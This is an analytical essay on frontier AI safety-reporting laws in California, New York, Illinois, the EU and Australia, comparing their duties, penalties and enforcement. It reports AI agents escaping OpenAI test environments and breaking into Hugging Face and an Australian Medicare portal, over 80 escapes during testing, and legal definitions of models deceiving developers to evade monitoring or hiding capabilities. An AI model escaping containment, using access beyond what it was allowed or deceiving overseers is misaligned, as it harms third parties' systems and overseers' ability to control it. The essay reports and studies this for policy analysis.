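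A large developer must publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The framework must address ten topics, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers. The topics include the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must review the framework every year and publish any major change within 30 days.

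Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model no later than its release. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must explain in general terms what they removed.

Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't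 obtain these documents through a records request.

New York and Illinois adopted the same core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer by the computing power it used, but an amendment replaced this with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the amendment, which the governor signed in March 2026, also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make detailed rules. California's emergency office has no comparable general power, so New York could end up with more specific reports under a similar statute.

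The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law with such a requirement.

The EU AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer whose model reaches the EU threshold must tell the European Commission within two weeks. The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

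A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter requires developers to give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where that would help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

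| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main target | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | As California | As California | Over 10^25 operations, any revenue |
| Public | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | Summary of training data, some safety summaries |
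| Regulator only | Incidents, internal-use risk summaries | Incidents | Incidents, internal-use risk summaries | Full framework, full model reports, incidents |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Compulsory annual audit | No | No | From 2028 | No, but the Code often requires outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
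| Substantive duty | Follow its own framework | Follow its own framework | Follow its own framework | Assess and reduce systemic risk |

The difference in penalties is enormous for a large company. A California fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that has only just reached the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum is

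0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million.

The comparison is a little unfair because California could find many violations in one episode, but it would still need to find several hundred to reach the European figure.

### Following a plan or reducing the risk

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The duty to comply is substantive, since a developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law even if its reports are honest. But the developer decides how demanding its framework is, because the law lists topics the framework must address without setting, for example, how dangerous a model may be before the developer has to hold it back.

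Suppose one developer promises four weeks of outside testing before every release, and another promises "testing appropriate to the risk". The first then releases a model after three weeks of outside testing, and the second after two days. The first developer has broken its framework and could be fined, while the second has probably complied despite testing much less. A company lawyer comparing the two would advise writing frameworks like the second one.

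Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, adds in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments. The group predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Article 55 of the EU Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply whatever a developer has promised in its framework, so the second developer in the example would have to defend two days of testing as an adequate assessment. If the Commission has serious concerns about a model, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market.

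The two approaches are closer in practice than they sound. The EU Act sets no numerical limit on risk either, and under the Code each developer writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The Act adds an official who can reject those criteria. How much this power matters will depend on whether the AI Office has enough staff and technical knowledge to disagree with a developer about its own model.

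American legislators considered duties more like the European one and dropped them. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It would also have required audits, which its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, left out of SB 53 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final RAISE Act doesn't include that ban.

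California deliberately chose to require reporting rather than set direct limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for Newsom after his veto, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". A later report for the Carnegie Endowment, *Trust but Verify* (2026), explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws.

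On this view, SB 53 could succeed without changing any developer's conduct, as long as legislators learned something useful from the reports. This standard is easier to meet than changing conduct, and it is sensible for a first law. But success would then depend more on the quality of the information, and much of the most useful information goes only to the emergency office.

### Promises before the laws

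Developers published safety documents before any law required them to, so the reports that have appeared since 2026 should be compared with that earlier practice. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and 16 had joined by the following summer. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect the model weights and report publicly on what the models could do.

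Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies using only public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it had disclosed nothing about it, so these low scores are better evidence of poor reporting than of poor security.

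At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a second promise, to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Sixteen signed at first and four joined later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025. If all 12 are signatories, 60% of the 20 had published one, slightly above the 55% of Scottish public bodies that filed their compulsory biodiversity reports in the latest round. However, METR's count came ten months after the deadline, and the AI companies were under international press attention.

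The frameworks were less thorough than one would expect from the filing rate. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or said which capabilities would make them pause development.

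They also calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion. Companies could therefore have closed a good part of their gap with the standard by copying competitors' frameworks, which were all public. Nearly half of the standard was not met by any company, at least in writing. Some of the criteria may have been too strict for a young industry.

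The broadest measure is the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues launched in 2023. It scores developers on 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, energy use and safety. The average score was 37 in the first edition. It rose to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers asked companies to report on themselves and some disclosed information for the first time in response. In December 2025 it fell to about 40.

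Part of the fall comes from changes in the measure, because the researchers had revised the indicators and scored a somewhat different group of companies. The fall is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that voluntary disclosure does not last. The differences between companies are more informative, because they all faced the same indicators. In the 2025 edition, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, while IBM scored 95, so a company could evidently disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business.

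Another weakness of the voluntary system was that developers could publish safety documents after releasing a model, or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its safety document in August. OpenAI published no safety document for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not a frontier model.

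SB 53 deals with the first two cases fairly well. It requires the transparency report by the day of release, so a three-week delay could now cost a company up to $1 million. A developer could still argue that an "experimental" version is not a release. The GPT-4.1 defence is also harder to use, because the law defines a frontier model by computing power rather than by the developer's opinion, but a capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations remains exempt.

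### The first year of compulsory reports

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so their filing rate would be almost no evidence of what the law achieved. Data on companies that had published nothing before, or had stopped updating their frameworks, would be more useful.

As in Scotland and Wales, nobody can calculate a proper filing rate yet, because there is no official public list of who is covered. Here the missing list is of large frontier developers, and companies do not usually announce how much computing power they used. The Carnegie report still treated two questions as choices for California to make in November 2026, namely which companies the law should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. Its contributors are well informed but not entirely detached, since some have gone on to jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI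 and the emergency office.

The confidential reports are even harder to count. According to Mondaq, the emergency office had not yet released its reporting system in early 2026 and asked developers to use the contact details on its website. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, without naming companies. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incident reports it has received, if any.

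Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, separate from the voluntary safety policy it had maintained since 2023. California law requires the company to follow the framework. If the voluntary policy promises more, breaking those extra promises does not in itself breach the framework, although a false statement about them could still be illegal. Keeping the documents separate leaves Anthropic free to set itself ambitious goals, but it also means that California may not be able to enforce the company's most ambitious safety promises.

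It is unclear whether the compulsory documents are better than the voluntary ones. The detailed scores by Stelling and colleagues and the 2025 edition of the transparency index both come from the months before SB 53 took effect, so they would be a useful baseline if somebody applied the same criteria again. But the comparison would have no control group, since nearly all the companies that matter are under the law and the European duties began only five months before it took effect.

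### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation that a developer had breached SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the first time it had done so for a release. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a non-profit group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level.

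These safeguards are meant to stop a model from working against its developer, for example by hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when a model with this capability could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and its own experts had not found that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

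Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a voluntary safety plan of its choice and "communicate honestly about it". The group also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI could easily have done so, since it wrote the framework and the law let it change the text if it published and explained the change.

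A representative of the Attorney General told Fortune that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but did not announce an investigation. The dispute does not establish that OpenAI broke the law. A court deciding whether it did would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote for itself, and the court might know little about what the safeguards would have achieved.

The reporting duty mattered in two ways. OpenAI's published report on the model gave the Midas Project the facts it needed, including OpenAI's reasons for not applying the safeguards. A few months earlier, the same complaint would have concerned only a broken promise, with no possible fine. Critics would have had much less basis for a complaint against a company with a vaguer framework.

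### An attack that did not count as an incident

The other test of the law came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED reported that Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. According to Politico's reporting, summarised in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack did not trigger California's disclosure or enforcement rules.

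To see why, it helps to go through the definition of a critical safety incident in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
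- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first and third require somebody to be hurt, and no injuries were reported. The second concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, so it would not normally apply to a stolen password. The fourth comes closest, and a determined regulator might have argued that it applied. But it excludes tests designed to provoke deception, getting out of a test environment isn't necessarily deception, and someone would also have to show that the escape made a catastrophe materially more likely.

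The deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, but Mondaq notes that the law does not define "discover". According to the state's later lawsuit, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days afterwards. A developer that monitors its models badly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. Very few incidents in the emergency office's first annual summary could mean that the models behaved well or that their developers missed some.

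In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed. Constantin describes it as the first major AI developer to do so. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organisation's security and exposing its confidential information. It also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development. The request is to OpenAI's credit, though the company had already been embarrassed by such an incident, and the same rules would also burden its competitors.

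*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener, by contrast, thought it had been a mistake to veto SB 1047 and sign the narrower law. SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack, but a duty to take reasonable care would at least have let the state ask OpenAI directly whether its test environment had been secure enough.

The European rules might have covered more of this, because the Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. However, the EU Act's main duties depend on placing a model on the European market. One of the models in the July attack was unreleased, and it is debatable how far the Act covers models that a company has used only internally. SB 53, by contrast, explicitly requires summaries of the risks from internal use.

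### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026. He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an insecure environment, missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids.

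California's two claims against OpenAI are for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. Neither requires that anyone was killed or injured. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and penalise each defendant $2,500 for each violation.

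At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. The total could still be large, because a court might count a misleading statement as a separate violation for each customer who relied on it, rather than as a single violation. The order to change how OpenAI tests its models probably matters more than the penalties.

The state's complaint cites more than 80 occasions during testing when autonomous agents escaped OpenAI's control, a number that the company had given to Bonta's office. No public safety report had included this figure. OpenAI identified these cases itself, and IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The public learned of the figure because the state investigated and published its findings in a lawsuit. OpenAI's framework describes what the company plans to do, so residents would not have learned the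 figure from it.

The state says this was still not enough, and accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri disputed this in a statement to the Associated Press, reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the Attorney General, and that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified.

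No court has ruled on the allegations. Even if the state wins, the case will be poor evidence that SB 53 works as a reporting law, since Hugging Face and OpenAI made the facts public when the law apparently didn't require them to, and the state is relying on powers it already had. Published safety statements may still matter, because a prosecutor can compare a company's public claim that it tests its models under strict controls with what happened. A large part of this complaint makes that comparison.

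Four non-profit groups had filed a suit a few days earlier against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SB 53 does not let private parties sue over breaches of its reporting rules, so the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on unfair competition law. It claims that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from their models.

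Some of the complaint's evidence comes from a different compulsory report. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and American securities law required it to warn investors of the risks. In an amended filing that November, it said that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Companies have a strong incentive to be frank in such filings because investors can sue them for omitting a serious risk. Readers of safety frameworks have no equivalent power.

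### Changes to the laws in late 2026

California has begun to add the independent checks that SB 53 lacks. Governor Newsom had signed two more bills by the end of September 2026, according to the CBS News report *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405.

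These standards will matter in Illinois too, if auditors work in both states. Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and hires its auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework will also give the best results to developers that promised the least. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, so the value of a critical audit will depend on whether that office acts on it.

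On 18 November, two days after the lawsuit, California published recommendations for further legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. Such standards would bring California closer to the European model, because a developer could then break the law even if it kept all its own promises.

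Federal policy is moving away from binding requirements. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to block state AI safety laws. In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with him that voluntarily commits them to "robust internal controls", as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If Congress replaced the state laws with a similar accord, developers would again be making commitments they could not be fined for breaking.

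## How far the evidence applies to AI developers

Nobody has yet measured whether the new laws change how AI developers behave, so any forecast has to draw on other sectors. An optimist could argue as follows:

- Reporting changed conduct in other sectors when certain conditions held.
- Reporting by AI developers meets those conditions.
- Reporting will therefore change how AI developers behave.

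The conditions that seem to have helped elsewhere are a known list of reporting organisations, comparable measures, readers able to act on the reports, checks on accuracy, and consequences for bad results. This list is a rough generalisation because no study varied the conditions one at a time. A missing condition makes an effect less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, recorded drinking-water violations fell even though customers had little power over their supplier and suppliers took their own samples.

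### A known list of reporters

The closest earlier case is Scottish climate reporting, where ministers named about 186 bodies and all of them file reports. California has no such list of AI developers, and specialists have disagreed about whether any developer would be on one. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside analysts who estimated that a few models exceeded the law's computing threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* said that none did, and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Developers seldom publish how much computing they use to train a model, which would settle the disagreement.

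A list of who must report matters less here than in Scotland because the main AI developers are few and well known. If Google failed to publish a safety framework, journalists would notice within days, whereas a health board's missing biodiversity report can go unnoticed for years. The uncertainty about who is covered affects companies near the thresholds, such as one whose revenue has just passed $500 million. Those companies are also less likely to have published anything voluntarily, so the lack of a list is a problem where the law could make the most difference.

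### Comparable measures

Researchers could study American power plants because a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour meant the same thing at every plant in every year. AI safety reports have no common unit like this. Developers told a committee of British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

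Comparing one developer with itself over time is no easier. Once a model gets nearly every question in a test right, the test can't measure further progress and the developer has to replace the test. The Toxics Release Inventory's growing list of chemicals caused a milder version of this problem. Researchers could limit their comparisons to chemicals listed throughout the period they studied, but few AI tests stay useful for that long.

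A rising test score is also ambiguous. A model that doubles its score on a hacking test has become more dangerous, but also more useful to engineers who look for security flaws. A fall in a power plant's emission rate is easier to interpret, because it means the plant has become cleaner. Readers need to know how much risk remains after the safeguards, and each developer estimates that in its own way.

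Some measures would be comparable across models. A law could require developers to publish how many weeks outside testers had with a model before its release, or how many days passed between discovering an incident and telling the victim. These figures would measure how carefully a developer worked rather than how dangerous its model was, so they would suit research on whether reporting changes developers' conduct.

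### Readers able to act

Mine owners improved their safety records after those records appeared in documents that investors read. AI developers have investors too, but their own staff may have the most leverage, since a rival would hire many of them. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But staff don't always use this leverage. Former employees told British MPs that commercial pressure, contracts and financial disincentives can discourage people from raising concerns.

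Watchdog groups read the reports closely. In September 2026 the Midas Project, which had already complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, accused OpenAI of a further breach. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and had not done so. Outsiders can easily see that an assessment is missing, but they will find it much harder to show that a published one is wrong.

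California's legislators also kept some of the most useful information from the public. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, amendments removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosures, leaving only the confidential summaries for the state. The mine-safety rule did the opposite. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that developers were using internally.

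### Checks on accuracy

In Gujarat, false readings were common while factories chose and paid their auditors. The main outside investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face also depended on the company's consent. OpenAI gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access covering 18 days from 26 June, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that, at OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. They stated these limits in their report, so readers knew what the investigation had left out.

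Some checks don't need the developer's permission, because an AI agent that attacks a website can leave traces on someone else's computer. *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (Whiteman, Gold and Saltman) reports that the research lab Transluce found agents had gone astray as early as March 2026, before the incidents already known. The targets included a university library in New Mexico and an Australian health statistics agency, and none of the attempts succeeded. Checks of this kind are a little like the repeat readings in Gujarat. But outsiders can't repeat a test that a developer runs entirely on its own computers, or see a dangerous result that the developer leaves out of its report.

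California has no inspectors for SB 53. At a hearing in August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Consequences and rivalry

The Gujarat regulator could close a factory, and the worst polluters had the most to fear. California's penalties are much milder. According to the Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The exemption protects an engineer who makes an honest but wrong estimate, but it will also make careless reporting harder to punish.

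Bad publicity probably harms a large developer far more than the fine does, which gives it a reason both to avoid incidents and to keep quiet about them. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. As KQED points out, other developers may have had failures that they didn't disclose. OpenAI has since faced official inquiries and a lawsuit, which a competitor that kept the same failures secret would have avoided.

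Candour can also help a company commercially. A bank choosing between two models may prefer the supplier that explains what went wrong last year, and researchers may prefer to work for that supplier. But the first company to disclose its failures takes a risk. Mandatory reporting reduces that risk because competitors have to disclose theirs too. This is a good argument for a mandate even if every developer is well motivated, provided that somebody can detect the ones that stay silent.

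AI reporting partly meets the conditions that reporters are known and readers have leverage, but it does badly on comparable measures, independent checks and legal penalties. The optimist's conclusion may still be true, but the evidence from mines and power plants supports it less strongly than the optimist assumes.

### Few developers and rare disasters

The national drinking-water study could detect a small change in violations because it covered tens of thousands of suppliers. SB 53's heavier duties cover perhaps a handful of companies, and the disasters it is meant to prevent may never happen. Suppose that, on average, AI would cause a catastrophe once every five years without the law and once every ten years with it. The chance of having no catastrophe in the first five years is

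e^(−5/5) ≈ 37% without the law and e^(−5/10) ≈ 61% with it.

Five quiet years would therefore be weak evidence that the law worked, even though in this example it halves the risk.

Near misses happen more often than incidents that cause harm, and regulators could learn more from them. Chemical plants and airlines track problems before anyone dies. The British committee listed the lack of compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten weaknesses in the UK's safeguards. In California, by contrast, amendments made during the drafting of SB 53 limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The law therefore leaves out many of the events that would be frequent enough to reveal a trend.

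One advantage of having so few AI developers is that a regulator could study each in depth. Two or three competent people could follow every major developer all year, whereas an official can't closely read thousands of water reports.

### Developers that published before the law

The big developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, so the selection effect is an obvious worry. According to The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law*, many of SB 53's requirements were already standard at large companies. Anthropic supported the bill. Companies that ask for a duty are probably those whose conduct it will change least, although they may hope it will change their competitors' conduct.

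The law could have a larger effect on developers that lag behind in reporting. The Decoder mentions criticism of xAI for not releasing its own safety tests. A deadline on the day a model is released might make such a company write a report that it would otherwise have written late or never. That would change the company's reporting, but not necessarily how carefully it tests its models.

A law can also work by preventing backsliding, so its effect should be measured against what developers would have done later without it. Suppose a developer's safety reports score 60 out of 100 in 2025 and, without the law, would have fallen to 45 by 2027 under pressure from rivals. If the law keeps the score at 60, a before-and-after comparison shows an effect of zero, but the true effect is 15 points.

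Such a decline is plausible. KQED cites a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that OpenAI temporarily paused some of its work on frontier models in August 2026 and slowed some training while it assessed its safeguards. No reporting law required this, though by then the whole industry knew about the Hugging Face attack. The pause is evidence that OpenAI responds to something other than a reporting law, perhaps its own alarm, the publicity or both.

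### When the developer writes its own duty

Scotland's biodiversity duty is vague, but Parliament wrote it and councils can't amend it, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to keep promises that they wrote themselves and can change.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of how reliable such promises are. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the careful one falls behind and the technology arrives anyway, with worse safeguards.

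This is a serious argument, and it would apply to any single company that made the same pledge. It also suits a company that wants to keep building. An outsider can't easily tell how much each consideration mattered, and Anthropic's staff may disagree about it.

Anthropic's new policy made a weaker promise than the old one but relied more on publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports. Researchers who score transparency could have recorded the change as an improvement if they had looked only at how much the company disclosed.

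Anthropic's rewrite of its voluntary policy took effect less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. It apparently broke no rule, because Anthropic keeps that policy separate from the compliance framework that California can enforce. If the pledge that the rewrite removed had been in the framework, Anthropic could still have removed it by publishing the new version with its reasons. The law would then have guaranteed that the public heard about the change, but the public heard about it anyway.

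Making promises enforceable might lead developers to promise less. The Future of Life Institute's findings fit that theory, but they also fit the simpler theory that competition intensified. Fear of enforcement is a poor explanation for Anthropic's change in particular, because California could not fine the company just for breaking the pledge. To keep developers from promising less, a legislature could set a minimum that every framework must meet, or require a regulator's approval before a developer weakens its framework.

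### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia gives some idea of how reporting works when no rule applies. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, an AI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching public spending on health. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

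Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
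| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability is real |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in the Australian government about the Medicare incident. It apparently didn't know about the incident for the first 54 days, then waited another 29 after finding it. According to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs, a search it began after its agents had attacked other platforms in July.

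No AI reporting law seems to have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government. SB 53 would have required a report only for a critical safety incident, and that report would have gone to California. California officials had already decided that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Medicare breach was less serious. Nobody was hurt, and the agent got around a website's defences rather than deceiving its developer. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect, and the EU rules were unlikely to cover an internal test that affected Australia.

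Australia had no rule of its own for such cases. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to its parliament that they had been free to decide whether to notify the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had been trying "to come up with a standard to apply" and that a law could provide one. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that criminal prosecution would be very difficult because prosecutors would have to prove intention or knowledge on the part of the person or company that deployed the agent.

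A deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If a rule had given OpenAI 15 days from 12 August, it would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour rule would have brought the notification forward by 26 days. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, so a duty to monitor agents might have achieved more than a shorter deadline.

A reporting duty might also have alerted OpenAI's senior management to the breach. Sam Altman, the chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September and did not mention it. Kwon told the inquiry that Altman hadn't known about the breach, although other people at the company had. If the law requires a senior person to approve a report, that person at least learns about the breach.

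A prompt report is little use if nobody reads it. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, OpenAI emailed its report to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, where it sat for about 36 hours. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that the government's systems had not detected the break-in either. A law that requires incident reports should therefore also provide an official whom developers can phone. The Welsh Government had a similar problem with contact details when it tried to send reminders to out-of-date addresses.

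OpenAI's voluntary reporting also had a gap. About a week before Albanese's announcement, the company published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six examples. The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* notes that the Medicare breach was not among them. OpenAI may have had a good reason for leaving it out, such as giving Services Australia time to fix the vulnerability. But the company chose the examples itself, much as a Scottish council chooses which actions to put in its biodiversity report.

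A rapid review commissioned by the Australian government recommended that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). In November the government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise developers for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports.

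According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a parliamentary committee suggested protecting candour by stopping regulators from using certain compulsory incident reports to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. This resembles the protection for pilots who report safety incidents, but a company would not escape punishment just by reporting first. The committee also wants evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the laboratories, who might notice an incident that the company had missed. These proposals are not yet law.

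### Supporters and critics of transparency rules

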